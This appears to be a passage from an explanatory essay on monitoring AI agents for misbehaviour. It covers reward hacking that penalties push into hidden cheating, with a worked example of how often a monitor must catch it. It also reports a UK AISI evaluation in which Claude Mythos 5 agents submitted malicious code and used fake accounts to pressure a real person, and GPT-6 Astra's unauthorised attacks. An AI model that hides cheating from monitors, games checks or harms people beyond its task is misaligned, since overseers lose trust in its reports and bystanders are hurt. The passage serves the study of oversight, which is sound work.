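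Rein considers current AI systems relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from people, because recent incidents left a lot of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records. This supports reading several channels after an incident. It is weaker evidence about agents that conceal well, because people can only examine the incidents they notice. Rein also warns overseers to treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted input. The more of an agent's writing a monitor reads, the more opportunity the agent has to influence it, which may partly explain what went wrong in the simulation with GPT-6.2 Astra.

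### Goals that nobody planted

Researchers plant goals so that they know the right answer and can count misses. But they can only plant goals they have thought of, and they usually do so in a short, separate stage of training. A goal that developed gradually over the whole of training might be more closely tied to the model's ordinary abilities and harder to pick out in its activations. It might also be easier to find, if it affected more of what the model did. Tests on planted goals alone can't establish whether such a goal would be harder or easier to detect.

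Goals that arise in training may also have escaped detection by the monitors used there. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) compares penalties for detected cheating to natural selection. In its mathematical model, a penalty restores honest effort on tasks the system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, the penalty replaces open cheating with hidden cheating whenever the disadvantage of hiding is smaller than the penalty it avoids and hidden cheating is more rewarding than honest work.

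As a simplified example, suppose a coding agent faces a task it can't solve, so honest work earns nothing. Hidden cheating earns 10 points if the monitor misses it and nothing if the monitor catches it, minus 1 point either way for the effort of hiding. The monitor then has to catch more than 90 per cent of hidden cheating before honest work scores better on average. If the deduction is only 0.1 points, the monitor has to catch more than 99 per cent. Few of the monitors in these tests come near either figure. Hochberg finds that withdrawing the reward for cheating, or rewarding honest reports that a task can't be solved, doesn't always favour concealment in this way.

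Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs. Probes on the trained models had given low scores despite some problems, which he found by rescoring the outputs using representations that training hadn't changed. Finding other failures required checking the models' behaviour. These results modestly support combining channels where training may have affected one of them. They suggest combining a probe on the current model, a fixed reference that the training can't alter, and tests of what the model does.

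UK AISI's investigation of Claude Mythos 5 compares monitoring channels on misconduct that nobody had planted. During an evaluation in August 2026, agents running on the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press a person into approving it. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers later gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing the attack would be harmful. They also read its raw reasoning.

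When asked, the model agreed that the attack would be harmful, but it attacked anyway when allowed to continue. The rate of attacks didn't fall when the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the evaluation. In its reasoning, the model justified the attack by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated. It never gave a false argument that they were real.

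No single channel would have revealed this pattern, which UK AISI calls motivated reasoning. The model's answers alone suggest that it knows the attack is wrong, its reasoning alone suggests that it is confused about where it is, and its actions alone fit either explanation. Together, the three channels make simple confusion unlikely, because a confused model should sometimes err in the other direction.

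Even so, the three channels don't identify what Mythos 5 was aiming for. It might pursue the assigned task almost regardless of the harm to others, or it might have learned in training to assume that everything in an evaluation is simulated, whatever the prompt says. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks fell substantially when researchers told it that anything not listed was out of scope. Testing Mythos 5 with a similar explicit prohibition would help separate the two explanations, since a model that merely thinks the target is simulated could still obey a rule against attacking it.

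Results like these may not hold for the next generation of models. During UK AISI's tests of unreleased models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*) tracked the properties that monitoring relies on and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. A developer who chose a combination for its results on last year's agents therefore has to measure its misses and false alarms again on newer ones.
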